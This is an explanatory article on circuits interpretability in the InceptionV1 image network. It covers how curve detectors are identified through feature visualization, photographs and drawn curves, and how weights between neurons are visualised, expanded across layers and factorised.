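# Tracing connections between concepts in vision networks: how circles are assembled from curves

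## What it means for one neuron to be built from others

A neural network for recognising images turns pixel values into scores for categories such as "Siberian husky" or "Eskimo dog". It does this through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes its output from the outputs of the layer before it. Numbers called weights set how strongly one neuron affects another. Training adjusts the weights to make the scores more accurate, and nobody decides what a neuron in the middle should respond to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) nevertheless reports many neurons that respond to recognisable things such as edges, curves, circles, wheels and dog heads. Because later neurons depend only on earlier ones, the weights must determine how curve detectors combine into a circle detector, or how detectors for eyes, fur and snouts combine into a dog head detector. Interpretability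 is the study of what trained networks compute internally, and one of its questions is whether a person can work out these combinations from the weights and check the answer.

### One detector at every position

The simplest design would connect every neuron to every pixel, but this takes many weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, gives the example of a 200 × 200 greyscale picture, where connecting 40,000 inputs to a first layer of 500 neurons takes 20 million weights. Such a layer also has no built-in information about how the pixels are arranged. If the picture shifts by one pixel, every value is multiplied by a different weight, although the content has hardly changed.

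A convolutional layer avoids both problems. Each neuron takes its input from a small window, and the same weights apply at every position, so a detector for horizontal edges works the same way in the top right corner as in the bottom left. The detector's output is a grid of numbers, one for each position, showing where it fires and how strongly. Engineers call this grid a channel. In the interpretability literature, "neuron" usually means the whole channel, that is, one detector across all its positions.

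A colour picture enters the network as three channels (red, green and blue), and deeper layers receive hundreds. A neuron has a separate small grid of weights for every input channel. To get its output at one position, the network multiplies each value in the window by the matching weight, adds up the products over all positions and all input channels, and adds a constant called the bias, of which each neuron has one. A last step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces any negative result with zero. For output channel b at position (x, y):

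out(x, y, b) = ReLU( bias(b) + Σ W[i, j, a, b] × in(x + i, y + j, a) )

The sum runs over the relative positions i and j inside the window and over the input channels a.

*Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with two input channels and a 2 × 2 window. The first channel has values 0, 1, 3, 4 and weights 0, 1, 2, 3, which gives 0 + 1 + 6 + 12 = 19. The second has values 1, 2, 4, 5 and weights 1, 2, 3, 4, which gives 1 + 4 + 12 + 20 = 37. The total is 56. If the signs of the second channel's weights were reversed, the total would be 19 − 37 = −18, and after the ReLU the neuron would output 0, even though its first input is as active as before. Adding a bias of 20 would raise the output to 2.

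When the earlier neuron is active, a positive (excitatory) weight makes the later neuron fire more, and a negative (inhibitory) weight makes it fire less. In real networks, inhibition and negative biases keep many neurons silent most of the time. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) measured one curve-detecting neuron across a large set of photographs and found that its value before the ReLU averaged about −200. It fired in 11% of cases and output zero in the rest.

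*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer's weights as an array with four axes, [relative x position, relative y position, input channels, output channels]. Fixing the output channel leaves the weights that feed one neuron. Fixing the input channel as well leaves a flat grid, 5 × 5 for instance, which is what people mean by the connection between two neurons. A positive number in the top row means that the later neuron fires more when the earlier one is active above the centre of the window, and a negative number in the bottom row means that it fires less when the earlier one is active below the centre. The connection therefore has a spatial shape, which a single number could not capture.

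### InceptionV1 and its early layers

Researchers first traced such connections at length in InceptionV1. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described the network, under the name GoogLeNet, as Google's entry to that year's ImageNet competition. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The winning entry combined the predictions of seven copies of the network, and the correct category was missing from its top five for 6.67% of the pictures. A single copy, given a single crop of each picture, had an error of 10.07%. Much of InceptionV1's appeal is that it is small by present standards. Distill, an online journal of machine learning research, put it at around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one by one.

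The early layers appear below in order, with the names that interpretability researchers use and the sizes from the design that Szegedy and colleagues published.

| Layer | Window | Grid of positions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 × 7 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 1 × 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3 × 3 | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | four branches | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | four branches | 28 × 28 | 480 |
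| mixed4a | four branches | 14 × 14 | 512 |

The grid shrinks because pooling steps between some layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The input picture is 224 × 224 pixels, so one step on the 28 × 28 grid corresponds to 8 pixels and one step on the 14 × 14 grid to 16. A 5 × 5 window therefore covers a larger piece of the picture in mixed4a than in mixed3b.

From mixed3a onwards, each layer consists of four parallel branches with the same input. One branch applies a 1 × 1 convolution, another a 3 × 3, another a 5 × 5, and the last pools its input before a 1 × 1 convolution. The layer then stacks their outputs into one set of channels. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the network to process the picture at several scales at once, but 5 × 5 convolutions over hundreds of channels require a lot of computation, so they put a 1 × 1 convolution before the larger ones. A 1 ×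 1 convolution mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions, and it can reduce many channels to a few, forming a bottleneck. In the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, it reduces 256 input channels to 32, from which the 5 × 5 convolution makes 96. The two steps need about 85,000 weights, while a direct 5 × 5 convolution would need about 614,000.

The bottleneck makes connections harder to trace because no weight runs directly from a mixed3a neuron to a mixed3b neuron in this branch. Every path goes through the 32 channels in between. Olah and colleagues therefore multiply the two sets of weights together. For a given pair of neurons, they multiply the weight leading into each bottleneck channel by the 5 × 5 grid leading out of it, then add up the 32 results. The sum is a 5 × 5 grid like that of an ordinary connection, but it is an approximation because the bottleneck has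 its own ReLU. As Dive into Deep Learning points out, this non-linearity prevents a 1 × 1 convolution from being folded into the next one. When a bottleneck channel falls below zero, it passes nothing on, but the multiplied weights still count it in full.

Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found all 30 curve-related neurons of mixed3b, including those for circles and spirals, among the 96 neurons of the 5 × 5 branch. If features fell into branches at random, each would have a one in five chance of landing there, and the chance of all 30 doing so would be below one in 10²⁰. The curves might instead be grouped there because they need room and the 5 × 5 branch has the widest window. Voss and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and reply that the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a, a neighbouring layer with rather similar features, specialises in colour and contains no curves.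 That is a fair reply, though it rests on a comparison of two layers.

Later work supports the observation itself. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) extracted features from the whole of mixed3b with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent a layer's activity with a few active features out of a large set. The features concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch were disproportionately curve detectors. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports similar clustering in layers mixed4a to mixed4e.

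### Features, circuits and readable weights

Olah and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents. Often a single neuron represents it, but sometimes a direction does, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. The distinction matters because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. A circuit is a part of the network made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In a convolutional network, each connection is a small grid of weights rather than a single number.

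Circuits in this sense often have fewer than a dozen features, so someone has to choose which to include. After multiplication through the bottleneck, a neuron in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b has 256 incoming grids of 25 weights each, or 6,400 weights in total. A diagram with half a dozen inputs omits nearly all of them. Researchers usually keep the inputs with the largest weights, and Voss, Cammarata and colleagues say they do not know how much the many small weights matter.

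A client is a later neuron that relies on an earlier one. A family is a group of neurons in one layer that detect different versions of the same thing, such as the ten curve detectors of mixed3b, each with its own preferred orientation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example of a circuit, in which a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1 feeds a client in the next layer that responds to whole circles. The same arrangement occurs at more than one scale, with small curves making small circles and large curves making large ones.

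*Zoom In*, published in March 2020, claims that once a person knows what the features at both ends of a connection are, the individual weights between them "become meaningful", and the person can read an algorithm off them. In the first layer, the weights are easy to inspect because the inputs are red, green and blue, so the weights can be drawn as a small picture. Deeper in the network, a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.3 between channel 104 and channel 342 without knowing what the two channels detect. *Visualizing Weights* compares the weights to the instructions in a compiled computer program and the neurons to its variables. To follow the instructions, a reader first has to work out what the variables stand for.

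Misunderstanding a neuron therefore leads to misunderstanding its weights. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) described first understanding the neurons correctly, then the weights that connect them. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with some 80% coverage in the early layers. These figures are the team's judgement of its own understanding, and Olah gave no threshold for "quite well" in the talk. They suggest why the early layers, where curves and circles are, became the place to try reading weights.

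Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata, colleagues at OpenAI, extended the work, and Olah presented the main ideas in a keynote at the 2019 VISxAI workshop. *Zoom In* then opened the Circuits thread on Distill, a series of short articles with invited commentary that ran through 2020 and into 2021. Its premise was to take literally the old idea that each layer of a deep network combines the previous layer's features into more abstract ones, and to see what people would find by studying a network neuron by neuron. People had looked at first-layer weights for years, and at the weights of toy networks, but as far as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues knew, no one had previously mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

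Distill labelled the thread's content early-stage exploratory research, and *Zoom In* calls its three main claims speculative. The claims are that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. *Zoom In* compares them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

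### Response, wiring and explanation

The claim that a neuron detects circles because it adds up curves has three parts. The first is about behaviour, that the neuron fires for circles and for little else. This can be checked by showing the network images and recording the neuron's output, without examining the weights. The second is about wiring, that curve detectors at suitable positions connect to the neuron with large excitatory weights. The third, expressed by the word "because", is that this wiring produces the behaviour and that nothing left off the diagram does.

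Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others, and the Circuits researchers kept at least the first two apart. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains that they published the behaviour of curve neurons in *Curve Detectors* and the neurons' construction separately.

The hardest step is going from wiring to explanation, because in a convolution an earlier neuron contributes its weight multiplied by its activity. A large weight from a neuron that is inactive in 89% of cases contributes nothing in those cases. A hundred weights of 0.05, each too small to draw, can together contribute more than a single weight of 3 if the neurons behind them are all equally active. The weights alone do not show which of these situations holds on real photographs.

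In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues accept a test that could prove them wrong. A person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights. Another test is to write the weights by hand, following the supposed algorithm, and compare the result with the original. *Curve Circuits* did this for curve detectors, and the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This match shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not whether the trained network also relies on something else.

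## Finding out what each neuron responds to

The meaning of a grid of weights depends on what the earlier neuron detects, such as arcs or dog fur. Anyone interpreting the weights therefore has to identify the neurons at both ends of the connection first, preferably using evidence other than the weights.

Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that the curve detectors in mixed3b really detect curves. Three use the network's weights, and the other four need only images and the neuron's output. A researcher can generate an image that makes the neuron fire, look at photographs that activate it to different degrees, draw artificial curves, or rotate a picture and see which curve detector in the family fires. All but the first are classic methods of visual neuroscience.

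Cammarata and colleagues used all four in *Curve Detectors*, mostly on a single neuron, 3b:379 (channel 379 of mixed3b). They also separated four claims that people often conflate when they say a neuron "detects" curves. Causality means that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, not something that usually appears alongside curves. Generality means that it fires for many sorts of curve, whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that it has no second, unrelated function. The family claim is that the curve neurons together cover every orientation. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A neuron that responded to clock hands would fail causality, but it would fire mostly on photographs containing round rims, so anyone who saw only those photographs would take it for a curve detector. A neuron that responded strongly to curves and weakly to whiskers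 would satisfy causality but not purity.

### Images made to excite the neuron

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, describes how to make an image that excites a chosen neuron in InceptionV1. The computer starts from random noise and uses calculus to find which direction to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation, and how much each change would affect it. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly in those directions and repeats the process. To visualize a whole channel, it raises the channel's activation across all positions.

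Without further constraints, this produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly but that rarely occur in photographs. To suppress them, researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image before each step so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. They can also restrict the search with a learned model of natural images. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may then be unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the model.

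Optimised images show what causes a neuron to activate more clearly than photographs do. A photograph of a clock contains a rim, hands, numerals and a wall, and the neuron might be responding to any of them. An optimised image starts as noise, so a shape appears in it because it raised the activation. Optimising an image for neuron 3b:379 reliably produces a curve with contrasting colours on its two sides.

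However, a single optimised image shows only one extreme. *Feature Visualization* describes unit 143 in mixed4a, whose image has eyes and downward-curving edges and suggests the top of a dog's head. When several images were generated together, with a penalty for resembling one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which pointed to fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. When Cammarata and colleagues added the same kind of penalty for 3b:379, they still got only curves. This is good evidence against a second stimulus that excites the neuron equally well, but a weaker secondary response could go unnoticed.

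### How far to trust the images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a neuron's visualization and its behaviour on photographs can be entirely unrelated. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that includes a classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image under optimisation. If D is a unit that responds to donuts, F one that responds to feathers, and k a very large constant, the circuit's output A amounts to:

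A = ReLU(D − k × E) + ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

On a photograph, the donut term is zero and A copies the feather unit. During feature visualization, the feather term is zero and the resulting picture shows a donut. With such circuits throughout the last layer, the visualizations changed completely, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Nobody suspects that training put a circuit like this into InceptionV1, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unmodified network. For each category's unit in the last layer, they compared how earlier layers responded to the unit's visualization and to photographs of that category. Through the first two thirds of the network, a cat visualization and cat photographs produced activity about as different as cat and aeroplane photographs do. The similarity rose only in the last third.

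They also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a function's highest and lowest points does not guarantee even a correct guess about whether a new image's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. A feature visualization approximates the input that maximizes a function, and many functions share a maximum but differ everywhere else.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues tested category units because the right answer for them is known in advance. Those units have the whole network beneath them, whereas 3b:379 has only a few layers beneath it, and its visualization is a simple shape that anyone can draw and test. These differences are a reason to expect a better result for curve detectors, but the experiment does not show one. The mathematical result rules out a guarantee from the extremes alone, but Cammarata and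 colleagues also used other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore and other methods to confirm.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a channel of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing optimised images and 92% after seeing photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

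The main argument for feature visualization is that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them, which this task does not test. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested it in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They covered part of a photograph with a square patch in one of two places and asked people which version would activate the channel more. People were right about 67% of the time with optimised images as a guide and 60% with no guide. Ordinary photographs, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the important spot, worked about as well as the optimised images, so the supposed causal advantage did not appear for the channels tested. Those channels came from the 3 × 3 and pooling branches, so they did not include the curve detectors of mixed3b, which are all in the 5 × 5 branch.

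The scores in the photograph-choosing task also need some caution. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two networks after replacing the strongly activating guide images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but they were 60.0% for ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. People could still see what the neuron did not respond to and choose by elimination. Elimination may also explain part of the 82% and 92% scores.

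Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the place in a new image where a feature would fire, or to describe the feature in words. Of the six vision transformers tested, people felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, but they were least accurate at clicking on the right place for those features, and their descriptions agreed least. A researcher's impression that a set of pictures makes sense therefore seems to be weak evidence that they have understood the feature.

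Recent methods try to make the images more natural. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the activity it causes in earlier layers has the same distribution as the activity caused by real reference images, rather than maximising the chosen neuron's activation. It gives more weight to activity relevant to that neuron. In a study with 58 people, the resulting images were easier to recognise than those from earlier methods. For an inner neuron, though, the reference images are crops of the photographs that excite it most, so the optimised images are a less independent check on those photographs.

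Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise both kinds of evidence. Optimised images drift away from natural ones, while a collection of top photographs depends on a finite dataset and an arbitrary cutoff. Because strong activations are rare, many of the selected photographs lie only just above the cutoff, and a small change to it can replace many of them. The researchers propose sampling images with probability proportional to p(x) × exp(β × s(x)), where p(x) is how common an image is in nature, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. Images that activate the feature more strongly become more likely, but none are excluded outright. In practice, the method needs a generative model to approximate p(x), which brings back the difficulty of telling the model's contribution from the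 neuron's.

### Photographs at every level of activation

Cammarata and colleagues avoided the cutoff problem by sampling photographs across the whole range of 3b:379's values before the ReLU, including the negative ones. Clear curves in the neuron's preferred orientation produced the highest values. Curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect produced lower positive values. Values around zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The neuron's response therefore falls off gradually as images become less like its preferred curve.

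Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, as curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve (more than 45 degrees off) or unrelated. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation. The labels separated well by activation, but many images that made the neuron fire had not looked like curves to Cammarata.

To find out why, the team multiplied the activity of each mixed3a neuron by its weight into 3b:379 and turned the result into a picture. In many of the disputed images, this brought out faint curves. Cammarata had found these images hard to judge by eye, because looking at hundreds of curves produces afterimages. *Curve Detectors* concludes that the neuron is sometimes better at finding curves than a person. That may be right, but the check isn't independent of the neuron, because it uses the neuron's own inputs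 and weights to settle disagreements between the neuron and the person. A texture that happened to excite the earlier curve detectors might well produce a curved picture too.

The neuron fires in 11% of cases, mostly very weakly, and strong activations are too rare to see on an ordinary frequency plot. Most of the images that would count as curves seem to fall where the neuron is silent or barely active, but labelling errors alone could produce this result. If a person wrongly saw a curve in 1% of a million silent cases, the 10,000 errors would far outnumber 1,000 strong, correct detections. For this reason, Cammarata and colleagues did not report what share of all curves the neuron finds.

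Cammarata and colleagues measured each activation level's contribution to expected value, which is the level multiplied by how often it occurs. If a neuron outputs 5 in 10% of cases and 500 in 0.1% of cases, both levels contribute 0.5 to its average output. This is a reasonable measure because the next layer receives the activation multiplied by a weight, so an activation of 500 has a hundred times the effect of an activation of 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of 3b:379's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The 55% is compatible with the neuron detecting only curves but does not establish it, since nearly half of the output comes from images in which a person saw no suitable curve.

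Expected value is also only a proxy for a channel's influence on the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured influence more directly in ResNet-50 by setting each channel to zero and recording how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31%. In the first block of layers, the top tenth accounted for 15%, not far above the 10% an even spread would give.

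This doesn't contradict the 55%, because Oikarinen and Weng ranked whole photographs by their average activation, whereas Cammarata and colleagues looked at single positions. Mixed3b has 784 positions, so a neuron that fires at 11% of them is active at about 86 in an average photograph. Oikarinen and Weng's result does show that a handful of top examples can establish little about a neuron. A researcher who looked only at the top examples for one late neuron in ResNet-50 would see its strong response to snow and skiing but miss its weaker response to dog-like animals.

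People also have trouble with the middle of the range. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses from people about 767 units in nine networks. People could tell which of two photographs activated a unit more about 80% of the time when the pair were the most and least activating in the dataset. In two of the networks, the researchers then used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when people had photographs as a guide, and almost to chance when they had optimised images. InceptionV1 was no harder to interpret than any of the newer networks, so its age does not explain the difficulty. The orderly decline that Cammarata and colleagues found for 3b:379 may therefore not hold for other neurons, and needs to be checked for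 each one.

### Drawn curves

Clear curves are rare in photographs and come without measurements of their radius or orientation. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew their own and varied both. The best drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and they had about the same orientation and curvature as its feature visualization. The neuron tolerated a wide range of radii. It responded to tight curves over a wider range of orientations than to shallow ones, which makes sense because a tight arc contains more orientations. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

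These drawings are the best evidence for generality. They can also be used to test whether the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation. It responds somewhat to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, and to an angle when one side lines up with the preferred curve. The response grew as the team rounded the angle into an arc. The method misses anything that nobody thinks of drawing, so a set of curves and angles can't show, for example, that a neuron ignores whiskers.

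Changes to a drawn curve that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so "fires for curves of this orientation" describes a tendency with sharp local exceptions. Edge detectors as early as conv2d1 are fragile in the same way. The neuron also responds to small lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect called combing, which is most visible in the feature visualizations. Curve detectors in other networks show it too, and there is a hint of it in macaque cortex. Cammarata and colleagues offer three possible explanations without choosing one. Curves in photographs may often have such lines (like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock), combing may help to detect fur, or it may be a by-product of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

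A more general objection is that image networks rely on texture and hardly use shape. The best-known evidence is a 2019 experiment led by Robert Geirhos, which used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this line of research and note that people often lack the words to distinguish an object detector from a detector of some texture that goes with the object.

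In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that reading. The texture in those images still contained pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. With a 6 × 6 grid it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

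That conclusion is compatible with a large role for curve detectors. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the squares of the 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels across. The curve detectors of mixed3b respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels, and shuffling the squares would break many of these. This is suggestive at most, because the experiment used a different network and did not look at curve neurons. Smoothing also leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds false edges that may also hurt performance. A more direct reply to the texture objection, for 3b:379, is that a plain drawn curve excites it very strongly.

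### Rotating the picture

If the curve neurons form a family, rotating a picture should activate them one after another. Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that activated a curve detector, rotated them in small steps and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each neuron's response rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, its neighbour started. This test is a good control for correlated content, because the objects, materials and colours in the picture stay the same while the active neuron changes. But it uses only photographs that already excite a curve detector, so it cannot reveal whether the neurons also respond to unrelated stimuli absent from those photographs.

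The ten curve detectors in mixed3b do not cover all orientations evenly. When measured with drawn curves, their responses left two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations help cover these gaps, and later work with sparse autoencoders found more curve features in them. The same measurements showed that curve detectors in the two preceding layers, conv2d2 and mixed3a, also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The team called these responses echoes and found none in mixed3b. Echoes affect how to interpret weights, because a positive weight from a mixed3a curve detector also passes on some response to the opposite curve.

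One layer later, in mixed4a, it is harder to be sure what a neuron detects. Neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. These make sense in photographs, where the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and Cammarata and colleagues think of it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They admit that at this depth, the choice between an abstract shape and a kind of object is partly a matter of judgement. That choice affects how a connection is interpreted, because a weight from 4a:406 to a later neuron could be a step in building a shape or in recognising cups and pans.

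Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the curve family, but it took months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and that a feature visualization and some photographs are usually enough to show what a family of neurons mainly does. This was true of the curve family. The photographs were necessary for 4a:406, because responses to drawn curves alone would have led to the wrong label.

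## Reading the weights between two neurons

Once researchers have a reasonable idea of what the neurons in two layers detect, they can look at the weights between them. *Visualizing Weights* describes how the Circuits team reduced the hundreds of grids that feed a neuron to a readable diagram.

### From one grid to a table of grids

The researcher first picks the later neuron, because the aim is to explain what makes it fire. Starting from the earlier neuron would instead show which later neurons it feeds into. The researcher then ranks the later neuron's input channels by the size of their weights and keeps those with the largest. A common measure of size is the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a channel's grid.

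Squaring keeps positive and negative weights from cancelling. In a 3 × 3 grid with 1s in the left column, 0s in the middle and −1s on the right, the weights add up to zero. The connection is still strong, since the later neuron fires more when the earlier one is active on the left and less when it is active on the right. The L2 norm of this grid is √6, or about 2.4. Ranking connections by L2 norm also puts strong inhibitory ones near the top, while a search for large positive weights would miss them.

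The norm of the weights is a rough measure of how strongly two neurons are connected. A 5 × 5 grid filled with weights of 0.2 has a norm of 1, and so does a grid with a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the earlier neuron has an activation of 1 across the whole window, the first grid contributes 5 to the later neuron and the second contributes 1. The norm also depends on the scale of the earlier neuron's activations, which is partly arbitrary. Doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the norm of every outgoing connection.

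The researcher draws each selected grid as a small picture, using colour for the sign and size of the weights, and sets the pictures side by side. A stripe or an arc is much easier to see in a picture than in a list of 25 numbers. The researcher also places feature visualizations of the neurons at both ends of the connection next to the grids. These are convenient labels because a computer can produce one for every neuron, but they can mislead, so they work best as reminders of what other tests have already shown.

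When two families of neurons interact, a table can show all the grids of weights at once, with a row for each earlier neuron and a column for each later one. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues show how colour contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, feed detectors for one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the contrast detector, which would be unlikely if the shape in each grid were an accident. Someone who understands one grid also largely understands the rest.

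Tables are harder to read when both families vary in the same way. Among detectors of coloured centres, each neuron excites the next-layer neuron for the same hue, tends to inhibit those for slightly different hues, and has almost no effect on those for very different hues. Readers can see this pattern only after they sort the rows and columns by hue and compare each pair's distance on the colour wheel.

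Researchers can also divide the weights by position instead of by channel. They take the weights from all input channels at each position and make a feature visualization of that combination. For one car-detecting neuron, the resulting mosaic shows windows above wheels. This gives a quick overview of a neuron, but it fails when the neuron detects several different things at the same position, because a single image has to represent all of them.

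### Multiplying weights across layers

Many connections of interest run between neurons that are not in adjacent layers, so there is no single array of weights to draw. The usual solution is the same multiplication that carries weights across a bottleneck. If W₁ holds the weights from earlier neurons a to intermediate neurons m, and W₂ the weights from those to later neurons b, the combined weight is:

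E[a, b] = Σ W₁[a, m] × W₂[m, b], summed over m

*Visualizing Weights* calls the results expanded weights. In a convolutional network, the grids also combine, so a 3 × 3 window followed by another 3 × 3 gives a 5 × 5 expanded grid.

Researchers usually compute expanded weights from gradients. The gradient of a later neuron with respect to an earlier one is the rate at which the later neuron's value changes as the earlier one's changes. In an ordinary network, this rate depends on the image, because the image determines which ReLUs are at zero. In a network with no non-linear steps, it is the same for every image and equals the product of the weights. ProGamerGov (2020) therefore included an option in code for the interpretability library Captum to replace every ReLU with a layer that returns its input unchanged, and every max pooling step with average pooling. The program then computes the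 gradient of the later channel at its central position. With this method, researchers don't have to find out how the network's code stores its weights.

Bottlenecks are the most common reason to expand weights. Many bottleneck channels respond to several unrelated things, and a weight from such a channel has no clear meaning. The expanded weight from a mixed3a neuron instead connects two things that people may be able to name.

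Expanding the weights across more layers can give a simpler description of what a neuron responds to. Neuron 208 in mixed3b detects a black-and-white centre. Its strongest inputs from mixed3a, calculated across a bottleneck, are five similar detectors at different positions that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back, to conv2d2, adds up the paths through all the intermediate neurons and shows that together they detect an absence of colour in the centre.

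This method ignores the ReLUs of the mixed3a neurons as well as the one in the bottleneck. Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, concede that removing the non-linear steps is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", but defend it as a guide to what would happen if the intermediate neurons did fire. That use is reasonable, but an expanded weight then describes only a possible influence, because a given photograph may not activate the intermediate neurons.

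Weights expanded over several layers often form smooth shapes that resemble pictures of electron orbitals. *Visualizing Weights* shows an example running from conv2d1 to neuron 268 in mixed3b, describes it as typical, and leaves its interpretation open.

### Weights between groups of neurons

Sometimes a direction, or weighted combination of neurons, is a better unit of analysis than a single neuron. *Zoom In* defines the weight between two directions as:

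n₁ W n₂ᵀ

Here n₁ lists how much each earlier neuron counts, n₂ does the same for the later neurons, and W holds the weights between them. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and the first earlier neuron has weights of 2 and −1 to the two later neurons, while the second has weights of 4 and 1. If n₁ = (1, 0.5) and n₂ = (1, 1), then n₁W = (4, −0.5), and the weight between the directions is 3.5. If n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0, 1), each direction is a single neuron, and the result is the ordinary weight between them, −1. In a convolutional layer, repeating the calculation at every relative position gives a grid of weights.

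High-low frequency detectors are the standard example of neurons that are easier to understand through directions. These fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine patterns on one side and smooth ones on the other. In photographs, they often fire where a sharp, textured object, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head, stands in front of a blurred background. Each neuron prefers a certain orientation, and together they cover all 360 degrees.

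The detectors might prefer an orientation because the earlier neurons are already sensitive to it, or because the network arranges insensitive neurons in different spatial patterns. The detectors' behaviour alone does not show which, so Schubert and colleagues looked at the weights from conv2d2. Most of the strong inputs to neuron 110 excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. These inputs form two groups, one responding to high-frequency textures and the other to low-frequency ones. The other detectors use the same two groups, arranged at different angles.

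To check that these groups were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple components. For the weight from channel a to detector b at relative position (i, j), the approximation is:

W[i, j, a, b] ≈ h(a) × P[i, j, b] + l(a) × Q[i, j, b]

The numbers h(a) and l(a) measure how strongly channel a belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency factors. P and Q are grids that show where each factor excites or inhibits each detector. The six detectors in the published diagram have 3 × 3 windows and 192 input channels, which gives 10,368 expanded weights. This formula replaces those weights with 492 numbers.

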